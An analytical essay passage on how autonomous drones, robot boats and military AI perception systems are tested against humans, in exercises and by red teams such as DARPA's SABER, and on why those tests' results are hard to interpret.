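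The simulator also put the human at a disadvantage because, as GTRI notes, fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality. GTRI adds that the outcome might have been different in a real aircraft. The 5–0 score is good evidence that a program can learn to manoeuvre a simulated F-16 very well. It is much weaker evidence of how the program compares with human pilots, because only the program was in the environment it had trained in. Repeating the match with noisy, delayed observations would have been an easy way to find out how much perfect information helped the program.

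DARPA (2020) announced that the wider programme, Air Combat Evolution, would move from the simulator to real aircraft to test algorithms and measure pilots' trust. For this, the Air Force modified the X-62A VISTA, a research aircraft derived from the F-16. AFRL describes the X-62A as a way to try out new behaviours quickly, within a larger system that also includes a digital test environment and flights of uncrewed aircraft for final validation.

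Pope and colleagues report that the programme ended with a live exercise involving full-size aircraft. Crowley and colleagues, who cite a 2024 news report of flight tests against a human F-16 pilot, count this as a successful move from simulation to physical aircraft, but say it left no clear standard for others to adapt. They don't give a score. The flights show that learned policies can control a real fighter in tests of this kind, but without results from a comparable series of fights, nobody can calculate how much performance dropped from the 5–0 result in simulation.

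### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing has produced more physical contests with published results than air combat has. Two or more drones fly together through a series of gates, and human pilots steer theirs by live video from an onboard camera. A mistake at full speed usually ends the race.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course. Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It worked out its position from its own camera and motion sensors, as a drone outside a laboratory would have to.

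To prepare Swift for the real course, Kaufmann and colleagues first flew it there with a *motion-capture* system, in which external cameras track the drone accurately. They compared those measurements with Swift's own estimates of its position and with the movements the simulator predicted. They added the differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. This corrected for the errors measured in real flight, but the corrections depended on that course, drone and lighting. They warn that the system can fail if the surroundings look different from those in training.

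Swift lost ten races, four after hitting its opponent, four after hitting a gate, and only two because it was slower. It couldn't detect its opponent, so it flew at the same pace whether it was ahead or behind. A human with a clear lead could slow down to avoid crashing. Human pilots could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had never learned to do.

The organisers of the April 2025 races in Abu Dhabi banned motion capture and precise measurement of the course. Each drone had one forward camera and had to complete two laps through 11 gates. MAVLab, a team from Delft University of Technology, won the knockout tournament against human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports official times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds in the team's first two heats. The pilots it beat in the semi-final and final had best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds in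 their other heats.

MAVLab's drone was clearly fast, but none of its three human opponents finished the heat against it. In the final, the drone didn't finish either. The organisers still gave it the win, presumably because it got farther before crashing. Someone else could have won on another day, even if every competitor had flown at the same speed as before.

Bahnam and colleagues compared the simulator's predictions with real flights. Since they couldn't measure their errors with motion capture, they relied on domain randomisation, varying the drone's properties in training, mostly by 40 or 50 percent. They trained several policies, some faster and some more cautious, and flew each one 100 times in simulation with properties varied by 30 percent. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates were around 10 percent for every policy and were much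 less useful, because the simulator didn't properly model errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images.

Some of those errors had causes that are easy to miss in advance, and a simulator can prepare a policy for a fault only after someone has noticed it. In hard turns, the force of the turn combined with vibration and noise to exceed the accelerometers' 16 g limit, and the false readings threw off the drone's estimate of its position. The policy that won the main time trial crashed in two of its first four flights for this reason. The team then changed the software to use the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone whenever the sensor reached its limit, and the next three flights succeeded. In other flights, long camera cables bent under acceleration and touched noisy electronics, which corrupted up to 75 percent of the images.

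MAVLab's drone also had no way to detect other drones. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it took off first, caught up with slower drones, flew into one and finished third.

The human pilots did better at the next Abu Dhabi races, in January 2026. TII Racing had the fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. But TII's drone lost a best-of-nine final 5–4 to the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim. In the early heats, Kim often let the drone lead, flew cleanly behind it and benefited when it crashed, according to Dajani (2026) in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover.

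In a four-drone autonomous race at the same event, two drones clipped gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course, all within seconds. The fourth completed the track alone. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said changes in lighting can affect the camera and disturbances from a nearby drone can make another lose control. Her team trains with simulated disturbances, but "sometimes, when you're racing for real, you only discover the problems after the flight".

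### Putting the other drones in the simulator

Geles and colleagues tried to prepare policies for other drones during training. A policy trained alone flies the fastest line through the first gate, and so does every copy of it. When four copies raced in simulation, they collided at that gate 85 percent of the time. The researchers therefore trained a policy against older versions of itself and a fixed group of 20 other policies, some of which ignored their rivals. They also simulated *downwash*, the air that a drone's propellers push downward, which can upset another drone flying through it. Their airflow model is coarse, but it encourages the policy to keep its distance from other drones.

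They then raced physical drones against Marvin Schaepper, a Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. The table gives the average share of a three-lap race that each side completed before crashing:

| Race | Autonomous drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on the course | 100% | 100% |
| One autonomous drone and Schaepper | 100% | 53% |
| Three autonomous drones and Schaepper | 92% | 58% |
| Four autonomous drones | 91% | – |

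Four copies of the policy completed about 90 percent of the race on average in simulation and 91 percent in physical races. That is a much closer match than the boats achieved on the Charles River, though the physical figure comes from only three races of four drones.

The match also depended on motion capture. Unlike Swift and the Abu Dhabi drones, these drones received their own position and those of all their rivals from an external tracking system. Geles and colleagues added measurement noise in training and sometimes hid a rival from the policy, but the real races did not involve the camera errors that had made crashes hard to predict in Abu Dhabi.

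Sensing also affects the comparison with Schaepper. Geles and colleagues attribute his crashes to the risks he took when he was behind, and they consider the policy's steadiness under pressure an advantage. That may be right, since he never crashed when flying alone. But he had only his own camera's view, while the policy received the position and speed of every drone, including those behind it. Kim also lacked this information in Abu Dhabi, and he complained of "dirty air" from the drone in front. Nine races against Schaepper are too few to separate the effects of his risk-taking from those of his narrower view. Geles and colleagues name onboard cameras as a next step, which would limit the policy to a partial view of its rivals and make its conditions more like the pilot's.

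## How human operators are tested

Kim and Schaepper raced against machines. In the first years of Aquaticus, people also played alongside robots, driving motorised kayaks with no overhead view of the game. Beason and colleagues write that until 2019 the project dealt mainly with trust, how people and robots interact, and how much a robot should do on its own.

In military exercises, by contrast, soldiers have to advance or guard a base while an opponent's drones fly overhead. The soldiers often use unfamiliar equipment that is supposed to help them. In both settings, a team can fail even when every machine works as designed.

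### In the kayak

*Aquaticus* (Novitzky, Robinette and colleagues, 2019) explains that games on water cost less and raise fewer safety concerns than similar experiments in the air or on land, while the player still sees only part of a complicated situation. *Wait, I'm tagged?!* (Franck, Chewar and colleagues, 2020) adds that the boats are easy to stop and need no government agency's approval to launch. But a game with people takes a lot of staff and equipment, and the researchers could run one only in summer.

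Each kayak had a joystick, a laptop, a compass, a GPS receiver and a headset. MIT's *General Orientation*, the script for briefing participants, explains that pulling a red lanyard stops the kayak's motor and that a person on shore can stop the robots by pressing a button. It says participants should stay 3 metres away from the robots, but that a collision is better than a dangerous attempt to avoid one. A collision still put a player out for at least the rest of the round.

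*Integrating a Multi-Modal Interface in an On-Water Human-Robot Teaming Testbed*, by Novitzky, Fitzgerald and colleagues, reports that the team played 13 games in the summer of 2018, from one against one to four against four. For the six full games, which had at least two vehicles a side, the team published the vehicles' tracks, the state of the game, video of the participants, and what people said to one another and to the robots.

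Players got nearly all their information about the game through headset audio, because the researchers wanted to imitate fighter pilots talking over the radio. They heard the referees and safety staff in the right ear and game sounds in the left: a bell when they entered a flag zone, a buzzer when they left it, and a synthetic voice that announced each tag and each captured flag.

Players also gave their orders by voice. A robot could attack the flag, defend it, cover the player or follow the player, and it did that task unsupervised until it got another. To change the task, the player held down a button, waited for a tone and said, for example, "Red Three, Defend". The computer repeated what it had understood and sent the order only if the player answered yes.

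Repeating the order catches mistakes in speech recognition, but it takes time. If the whole exchange takes eight seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time, which is farther than the range of a tag. The exchange also occupies a player who is steering and listening for news of the game. Because of the noise, the researchers had every participant practise the commands while driving at full speed.

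Before these games, Novitzky, Dougherty and Benjamin (2016) had used the speech system in *A Human-Robot Speech Interface for an Autonomous Marine Teammate* to compare how people responded to human and autonomous teammates. The teammate escorted the participant and held position at a place of interest, with no opponent trying to interfere. Capture the flag added an opponent, and most of the trouble that players reported came from losing track of a changing game.

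### Robots that guard the flag without being able to tag

Franck and colleagues report that many players forgot the wording of the commands. Some didn't notice that an opponent had tagged them, so when they pressed the button to tag an opponent or grab a flag, the shoreside computer rejected the request. The synthetic voice had announced the tag, but players couldn't look up an announcement they had missed.

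The same thing happened with the robots. A tagged robot heads home on its own to become active again. If its human teammate orders it to defend before it gets there, it stops heading home and circles the flag instead. It tries to tag every opponent that comes near, but the computer rejects each request. The player believes the flag is guarded even though the robot can't stop anyone.

Franck and colleagues consider the player's lack of awareness the main issue, but the robot's behavior also contributed, because it had the information it needed. If the robot had finished untagging before following the order, or replied that it was out of play, the order would have caused only a short delay.

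The briefing may have added to the confusion. The orientation script gives the tagging range as 10 feet for participants but 10 metres for robots. The software used 10 metres for everyone. Participants were also supposed to stay 3 metres from the robots, which is almost exactly 10 feet, so anyone who followed both instructions would have passed up nearly every tag. No sound signalled that an opponent was in range, so players might not have discovered the mistake. The 10-foot figure is probably a slip, and briefers may have corrected it aloud. Even so, a person's score in such a game depends on the instructions as well as on skill.

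The researchers wanted to add pictures to the sound. They designed icons to show whether the player was out of play, carrying the flag, in a flag zone, or close enough to tag an opponent. They sent the designs to 40 potential participants, of whom 17 replied, and kept the icons that people identified most accurately. They then built a light-up panel for the kayak. They planned an experiment in which every participant would go through the same confusing series of events, some participants with the panel and others with sound alone, and then be asked what was happening in the game.

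Franck and colleagues proposed an augmented-reality display that would lay symbols over the player's view. It would show the wording of the commands, the robots' current tasks, an arrow pointing towards each robot, and red or green marks to show who was out of play. Too many symbols could overload the player in a new way, so each could be switched on or off separately. They planned to develop the display in a virtual-reality version of the game, where experiments can run all year.

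They also suggested two ways to measure awareness. One is to pause the game now and then, ask the player about its state, and count the right answers. The other is to place the player in a game where a robot is already tagged and circling the flag, then time how long the player takes to notice and send it home. The second measure is closer to what matters in play, and it doesn't interrupt the player with questions that hint at what to look for.

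Both papers present plans and prototypes, so they document the problem much better than any solution. West Point's Human-Robot Teaming Lab, which Novitzky founded in 2020, still calls situational awareness "an ongoing and difficult problem".

### Why players trusted aggressive robots

*Preliminary Interactions of Human-Robot Trust, Cognitive Load, and Robot Intelligence Levels* (2018), a pilot study by Novitzky, Robinette and colleagues, measured trust with a questionnaire. A person played capture the flag against robots of different intelligence levels, then answered questions about how much they would trust each robot as a teammate.

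The pilot study also explored heart rate as an approximation of *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task demands. Heart rate can be measured without making the player stop to answer questions. However, in a game on a river, a player's heart may also beat faster from excitement, fear of a collision or the effort of bracing against waves. A change in heart rate is therefore hard to interpret without a second measure of workload.

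In the best-known result, participants over seven competitions indicated more trust in robots that behaved more aggressively (Robinette, Novitzky and colleagues, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust During Teaming in a Real-World Testbed*, 2019). The games were half-court, with one person against one robot, so participants were judging a machine that had just been their opponent and had not seen how it behaved with a teammate.

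The finding reflects opinions that opponents gave in a questionnaire, but whether a robot deserves trust depends on how well it does the job. Suppose a player can stop 3 of every 10 attackers alone, while a robot stops 4 in calm water but only 2 in a strong current. The player should leave the defence to the robot in calm water and take over in the current. A player who gives the robot the same high rating in both conditions is right to trust it in calm water and wrong to trust it in the current, but the ratings don't show the difference.

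The participants may well have been right about aggressive robots in this game. In October 2023, the boats that attacked scored far better than the learned policies that stayed near their own flag. But aggression could also impress people for poor reasons. A robot that charges is easy to notice and makes the game harder for its opponent, while a good defender may spend most of the game waiting. A teammate that always attacks also leaves someone else to guard the flag.

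People's reported trust in a robot also depends on things that have little to do with its ability. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) found that trust ratings fell as people's mental load rose. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that trust rose under high load. Both results may be correct, since the tasks differed, but together they make it risky to treat a trust rating as a measurement of the robot. According to the subtitle of *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), a study with a robotic dog, people trust an attentive partner "Even if You are Wrong".

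One aim of the pilot study by Novitzky and colleagues was to develop guidelines that would help designers reduce cognitive load and increase trust in robot teammates, but more trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the robots too little. In a U.S. Marine Corps account of tests with an unmanned system, researchers concluded that marines would trust the system more if they took part in its development from the start, and one researcher thought that trust might grow with training time. Marines could learn from experience when the system fails, or they could simply become comfortable with it, and a higher trust rating would not show which had happened.

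Researchers could get better evidence by recording when a player leaves a task to a robot and when the player takes over, then checking whether the player or the robot would have done better. The 2018 recordings contain orders, positions and the state of the game, so they might support part of such a study. They can't show how a robot would have done if the player hadn't interfered, but a simulator could replay the situation with a different order.

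### What experience adds

Practice could solve some of these problems without new equipment. *Insights into Expertise and Tactics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Semmens, Robinette and colleagues, 2019) looked for measures that separated winning teams from losing ones in four of the recorded games. These included the players' experience, how they communicated with their robots and how efficiently the robots worked. The only measure that predicted the outcome of all four games was how much the robots took part in attacks.

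This fits with the players' trust in aggressive robots, but four games are very few. If a measure had nothing to do with winning, the winning team would still have the higher figure in all four games one time in 16. With eight unrelated measures, the probability that at least one of them would do so is

1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 0.40

or about two in five. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a team that is comfortably ahead can afford to send its robots forward. The result is best treated as a hypothesis to test on new games, by telling some teams to attack with their robots and others to keep them at home.

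The four games don't show that experience is useless, either. A player's experience might affect when they intervene, which a count of orders would miss. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studies this more directly, with people who supervise a robot remotely and can redirect it by setting points for it to travel through. It compares when people of different skill levels step in, where they place the points and how well the robot does afterwards. The study argues that people need to be able to step in on their own initiative and that robots also need to be able to ask for help. For example, a tagged Aquaticus robot that had just received an order to defend would have had good reason to ask.

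West Point's lab has since begun researching training, to learn how to make people effective in mixed teams as quickly as possible. West Point is also working with the Naval Postgraduate School to study how people learn tactics. Virtual reality helps too, because a beginner can play many more games in it than in a summer on the river.

### Free play under drones

The Army runs free play on a much larger scale than two kayaks a side. Commanders on both sides choose when to fly their drones and when to jam the other side's radio links. Umpires keep the exercise safe and fair. The drones don't have to be sophisticated, because the exercise is usually meant mainly to test the soldiers and their new equipment.

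The fourth round of Project Flytrap took place in July 2025 at training areas in Germany and Poland. The units were the US 2nd Cavalry Regiment and Britain's 1st Royal Yorkshire Regiment (Lopez, 2025, *Army's Project Flytrap Advances Defense Secretary's Drone Dominance Agenda*). Troops fought each other with small drones and counter-drone equipment while testing eight systems from four companies. These systems combined radar, cameras, microphones and devices that detect or jam radio signals.

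Most such equipment was built to guard a fixed place. Colonel Donald Neal, who commanded the cavalry regiment, said his soldiers had to find out how to use it in a unit that attacks in vehicles. Company engineers stood next to the soldiers, changed the equipment when soldiers complained, and let them try again. This improves a product quickly but is a poor way to measure its performance, because the equipment may change from one test to the next.

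Neal found fault with the Army's own staffing. He said that units from about the battalion commander's level up probably need people who can manage data and handle software, and that the Army may not have those skills throughout the force. He called the finding preliminary.

Flytrap 5.0, a month-long exercise in Lithuania in the spring of 2026, was larger, with nearly 1,000 participants. *FlyTrap 5.0* (Wright, 2026) records a press conference at which soldiers described the exercise. In the central contest, a US cavalry troop of about 150 soldiers faced a British company of paratroopers, who flew their own drones against the Americans. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Kruck, the squadron commander, said the two sides had roughly equal capabilities and that "we were letting them just fight it out".

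Kruck said that a system may have to work for an hour in airfield tests, but in Lithuania it had to work after 8, 12 or 36 hours, with tired soldiers. The weather there could change from sunshine to snow and gusts above 30 miles an hour within a day. Each side massed its drones to overwhelm the other. Tens of drones were in the air at once, though probably never a hundred, and all were in the US military's two smallest size classes.

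Soldiers named several faults and gaps:

- The jammers covered too narrow a range of frequencies, so they could stop only some of the drones. Sergeant First Class Tyler Harrington called wider coverage a major need.
- The British drones flew farther because they passed their signals through relays and a stronger radio network. Harrington wanted his own side to adopt this for the next exercise.
- The picture of the airspace became so crowded that it could quickly overwhelm the people using it, even with a plan and control measures in place.
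- Soldiers had to learn to tell drones apart by sound. One-way attack drones made a higher, faster buzz than reconnaissance drones, but the unit had no full training programme for this and Harrington was trying to add it himself.
- Some of the companies' equipment didn't fit the regiment's Stryker vehicles. A platoon with 3D printers and lathes made mounts and brackets for it during the exercise.

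The crowded airspace is the most interesting of these, because better sensors can make it worse. Before such sensors arrived, Kruck's command post mainly dealt with enemies on the ground. Now it also received reports of small drones crossing its sector, which added to the work of the staff who directed artillery. Someone had to decide whether a drone was friendly, whether to jam it, and whether jamming would also cut off the unit's own drones. All this came from a fight between two companies. Kruck said the picture became clearer as the unit kept testing and connecting the systems.

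Nobody at the press conference would say how many drones the troops had shot down. Kruck said analysts were still collecting and checking the data, and that what people had seen during the fighting was anecdotal. Another officer declined to discuss how individual systems had performed. The list of faults is credible, since soldiers had little reason to invent them in front of reporters, but without those figures it can't be used to rank the equipment or estimate how often drones got through.

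### Defending bases at home

A cavalry troop on exercise in Lithuania can jam a drone if it has a jammer, but a guard at an American base may have the equipment and still be unable to use it, because the airspace is full of civilian aircraft and several agencies are involved in the decision. Two exercises in 2025 dealt with this problem: a tabletop exercise and one with real drones.

The Pentagon's office for countering small drones ran the tabletop exercise in March 2025 with support from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. *US JCO tests homeland counter-drone response*, from the trade site C-UAS Hub, describes the exercise as the sixth in a series. More than 100 participants from over two dozen federal agencies had to respond to imaginary intrusions by several drones at Fort Bliss in Texas and Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The drones differed in route,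 height and degree of threat.

Much of the discussion was about who should be in charge. The participants agreed that US Northern Command, which defends US territory, should take over in three situations: when a swarm overwhelms a base's defences, when drones appear at several important bases at once, and when an incident damages public confidence in the military's security. They also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) remained cautious about jamming or faking GPS signals except in extreme cases. People who know the rules can test these questions of authority well without flying any drones.

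A tabletop exercise is less suited to testing equipment. C-UAS Hub writes that the exercise validated portable counter-drone kits that Northern Command could send to a threatened base. No kit had to detect a drone, so the exercise can at most have shown that participants considered the kits useful in the scenarios. The participants also discussed calling on National Guard teams that can respond within 90 minutes. The foam-wing drones that the Naval Postgraduate School flew in 2015 could stay up for about 50 minutes, so a drone like that would be on the ground before the team arrived. The team could help against repeated intrusions or with the investigation, but the base would have to deal with the first drone itself.

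The live test took place in November 2025 at Fort McNair in Washington, near Reagan National Airport. Lacdan (2025), in *Army contributes to DOW-wide augmentation of counter UAS capabilities*, reports that pilots launched drones from three directions around the fort and from a point across the water. One launch site represented an insider. On each of four days, the pilots flew from about 9:30 a.m. to 3 p.m. and again from 2 to 5 a.m. Personnel at Fort McNair, a nearby air base and the Washington Navy Yard had to find the drones and respond.

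Lieutenant Colonel Brian Reynolds, one of the two planners, said that such systems are usually tested in a desert or another remote place and rarely where they will have to work. Holding the test in a city made it more realistic by adding buildings, radio traffic and airliners. The opponent was less realistic, because the pilots alternated between hovering, circling and intruding, which resembles a standard set of tasks more than free play. The planners also spent nearly 60 days on preparations and needed permission from the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration. If the guards knew the schedule, they also knew when to expect drones.

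The public account gives no detection rates, and its clearest statement about a fault is doubtful. Lacdan quotes Reynolds as saying that the installations were "not overlapping our capabilities" and combining them in one shared picture, but in the next sentence Reynolds describes how they share early warnings with other agencies. "Not" could be a misprint for "now", in which case Reynolds was describing a success.

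### Machine, person or link

The failures in these games and exercises fall into six groups. In the table, "the link" means everything that carries information or orders between people and machines, including displays, radios and the wording of commands.

| Failure | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A player doesn't notice an opponent's tag | Link: the announcement comes once, by ear |
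| Identification | Soldiers sort drones by sound without full training | Person |
| Communication | A player forgets the wording of an order | Person and link |
| Authority to act | A base has a jammer but no permission to use it | None of the three: the rules |
| Overload | The air picture becomes too crowded to use | Link and person |
| Misplaced trust | A player relies on a tagged robot to guard the flag | Machine and link |

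Few of the failures in these accounts were caused by the machine alone. The narrow-band jammers are the clearest case, because neither training nor a better display would let an operator block a frequency the jammer can't reach. Sensors probably missed some drones too, but nobody has published figures for this from Flytrap or Fort McNair, so machine detection may be a bigger problem than the table suggests.

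Delays over authority don't fit the division. Operators can see the drone, recognise it and have a working jammer, but still have to wait for permission to use it. The remedy is to agree in advance who may do what. An exercise can't reveal this failure if the umpires grant every permission beforehand, and it will make the defence look faster than it would be in a real attack.

How the remaining failures are labeled often depends on which remedy seems easiest. If a robot circles the flag but can't tag anyone, the failure could be attributed to the player for giving a bad order, to the link for not showing that the robot was out of play, or to the machine for obeying. An experiment could compare the remedies by training one group of players, giving a second group a display that shows when a robot is out of play, and having a third group play with robots that finish untagging before they obey.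 Franck and colleagues' stopwatch test could then be used to measure which group has a working guard soonest.

Flytrap can't separate the causes in this way, because soldiers, software and tactics all changed during the same month. The air picture in Lithuania may have cleared up because the new systems improved, or because the staff had practiced enough to read a crowded screen. Which one it was matters to the next unit, because it will get the software but will have to practice for itself.

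## Deception, hacking and moves outside the rules

The British troops at Flytrap chose when to fly their drones and how many to send, but even free play leaves much of a test fixed. The designers of any test make some assumptions, such as that people will walk up to a sensor or that a position report is true. An opponent who wants to win has good reason to attack these assumptions, because designers mostly prepare for the threats they have thought of.

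Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of people who walk towards it and 90 percent of people who crawl. If one person in a thousand crawls, its overall miss rate is

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.90 ≈ 0.051

which is hardly worse than the rate for walkers. Once an opponent finds out about crawling, though, all its soldiers will crawl, and the detector will miss 90 percent of them.

A game can expose this weakness only if its rules let players crawl. Organisers may have good reasons to require players to approach upright, such as safety or making runs comparable, but the detector can then pass the test despite the weakness.

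### Marines under a cardboard box

The best-known case comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book on AI and military power by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it, quoting the book. In its Squad X programme, DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad in a city. A squad of marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to supply training data. On the seventh day they played a game against it, which any marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

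PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle and detected none of the eight marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it, smiling. The quoted passage doesn't cover the other three.

The detector learned from examples of people walking, which gave it little information about how to treat a rolling body or a moving box. Scharre calls this *distributional shift*, meaning that a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. A human sentry who had never seen a moving box would still find it suspicious, knowing that boxes don't move by themselves.

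Unlike the researchers who beat KataGo, the marines didn't need to train an adversary over millions of games. But they had the unusual advantage of knowing exactly what the detector had been trained on, because they had supplied the data themselves. An enemy would have to guess, but would also have more than a day to try things. The rules also helped, because they set the goal of touching the robot and left the method open.

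The story is much less well documented than its fame suggests. It rests on what Phil Root, then a senior DARPA official, told Scharre. According to DARPA's *Dr. Phil Root*, he had managed Squad X, so he was in a good position to know, and he had no obvious reason to invent a failure in his own programme. But he was telling an amusing story from memory. Futurism notes that it is unclear when the test took place. In July 2019, DARPA described a recent Squad X field test with marines at Twentynine Palms in California, which may have been the occasion. Some details have also changed in retelling. A summary by WashU (2023) gives 300 yards instead of 300 metres, and a week instead of six days.

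The most important missing figure is how many marines the robot would have detected that day if they had walked up to it normally. Without it, nobody can tell how much the somersaults and the box contributed. Eight marines is also a very small sample. A detector that caught each of them 30 percent of the time would still miss all eight in about one game out of 17, and the evidence is even weaker because two of the pairs moved together.

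Squad X was meant to support a squad of people, who would presumably have heard the marines giggling in the box. The game tested only the sensor, so the sensor's failure doesn't mean that the squad would have failed. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result was not a guide to what AI could do in 2023. Engineers could add boxes and somersaults to the training data, but judging by the repaired versions of KataGo, this may stop only the tricks already seen. The anecdote illustrates well how such a failure comes about, but it provides no usable estimate of how often it happens.

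### A standing red team for battlefield AI

Researchers have developed more deliberate ways to fool machine perception. RAND cites work from 2017 in which a large sticker with a colourful pattern could fool object-recognition programs, both in digital images and in the physical world. It also cites a 2018 review that found many of the attacks in this research unrealistic or contrived. According to *SABER*, the web page of a DARPA programme meant to measure the risk to military systems, that risk remains largely unknown because researchers typically test such attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

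SABER is a two-year effort to build a red team that attacks the US military's own AI-enabled vehicles. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a planned series of exercises in realistic settings instead of one-off checks. The red team is supposed to keep adding new techniques as researchers invent them, rather than work from a fixed list of attacks.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's briefing for possible contractors, describes two exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle has to cross difficult terrain to reach a goal, and the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, an autonomous drone with rotors flies a reconnaissance or strike mission, and the red team tries to make the mission fail. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the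 end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The vehicles stay broadly the same, so changes in the results should mostly reflect what the red team has learned.

In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argued that testers have focused too much on the AI model. An attacker can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data or the links that carry data to the model. His briefing lists eight points where this can happen between the outside world and the model's output. Camouflage and decoys count as attacks, so the marines' cardboard box would have counted as one.

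The red team gets a score of its own:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale, and the three weights θ add to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. The first experiment sets the baseline, and the goal for the fourth is an R 40 percent above it.

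Suppose the weights are equal, an attack cuts the ground vehicle to 60 percent of its usual speed (so P is 0.6), T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. The average of the three is 0.5, so R is 2. If the red team learns to produce the same attack in half the time at half the cost, R rises to about 2.9 and the team passes its goal of a 40 percent increase, although the vehicle drives no slower than before. If time and cost stay the same, the team has to cut the vehicle to about 17 percent of its usual speed to reach that goal. Counting time and money is reasonable, since an enemy is most likely to use cheap attacks. But anyone who wants to know how well the vehicle held up needs to see P by itself.

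The drone version of the formula seems to contain an error. Bastian's table uses the mission failure rate to measure performance under attack. P would then rise and the red team's score would fall when the red team caused more failures. The formula works as intended only with the success rate under attack.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) permits every method of gaining access, including hacking and radio jamming, as long as the attack takes effect on the AI parts of the system. A cyberattack on the blue team's command computers is therefore out of scope. SABER can measure how easily an opponent can mislead the AI, but a real opponent would use whatever method was easiest, which might be plain jamming.

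DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows about a system, from its full inner workings to very little. This could show how much an attack on vehicles depends on access that an enemy wouldn't have, which the Go experiments left open. The red team may prepare corrupted training data, though DARPA doesn't guarantee that the blue team will train on it. Since a person supervises the vehicles, the red team's effectiveness will depend partly on how much it degrades that person's decisions.

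SABER's blue team will receive feedback, but the programme doesn't include making the team's vehicles more robust or having the two sides repeatedly respond to each other. It can therefore find weaknesses but not test whether a repair would survive a new attack.

DARPA has shown similar vehicles in public without such an opponent. At Fort Knox in Kentucky, four autonomous ground vehicles from its RACER programme searched for simulated enemies, and the team fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away after a human approved the shot. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* doesn't mention anyone trying to fool their sensors. In the SABER FAQ, a prospective contractor asked whether the red team would have to defeat all of RACER's cameras and laser sensors at once. DARPA answered that the red team would need to consider effects on multiple sensors.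 Defeating several types of sensor is harder than defeating a single camera, because a sticker that fools a colour camera may not affect a laser sensor.

The work began later than the 2025 announcements might suggest. HigherGov (2026) lists a contract with BAE Systems worth up to $3,888,370, running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. The solicitation for it attracted 51 bids. BidPulsar lists another contract, with Lockheed Martin, for $4,699,075. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a third in May, for $4 million over two years. Kitware will develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

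If the programme's schedule began on 1 February, the ground-vehicle exercise was due to start in June 2026, after four months of preparation, and the first two experiments were due by the end of August. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results by early October. Outsiders may never see the details, because participants need at least a SECRET clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. SABER is evidence that the US military considers the problem serious and has paid people to study it, but the size of the problem is still unknown.

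### Hacking contests on drones and satellites

SABER excludes attacks that affect only ordinary computers and radios. Hacking contests specialise in them. When the target is a vehicle, a contest can test four main classes of weakness:

| Weak point | What depends on it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Orders to the vehicle and data from it | An outsider blocks, reads or replaces messages |
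| Navigation signal | The vehicle's estimate of its position | The vehicle goes to the wrong place while everything else works |
| Onboard software | Steering, sensors and safety functions | The vehicle stops following its operator's orders |
| Ground station | The operator's view and control of the vehicle | The operator loses control or sees a false picture |

Robot boats have all four weak points. In Aquaticus, for example, a false GPS position could make the shoreside computer record a boat on the wrong side of the midline and reject a valid tag. The competitions give teams no points for trying this. A boat that wins at Aquaticus has beaten opponents that tried to outmanoeuvre it but did not deliberately attack its radio or satellite signal.

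The CyberDrone Challenge, founded in 2024, trains students to look for such weaknesses. According to Cyber Defense Insights, the contest covers radio signals, hardware internals and software analysis, and uses both real vehicles and representative targets. Online hacking contests can teach much of the software work to far more people, but they don't usually teach students to work safely around a live radio or a drone with spinning propellers.

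Cyber Defense Insights recommends starting with software that students can study offline, then moving to simulated radio signals, and only then to live equipment in a controlled setting. It also recommends that organisers get permits, coordinate radio frequencies and write down which attacks are allowed. Written rules make sense because a student who transmits on the wrong frequency may interfere with people outside the contest. There is less support for the claim that these contests produce skilled recruits and find real vulnerabilities, because the commentary is unsigned and gives no results, such as how many weaknesses students found or whether manufacturers fixed them.

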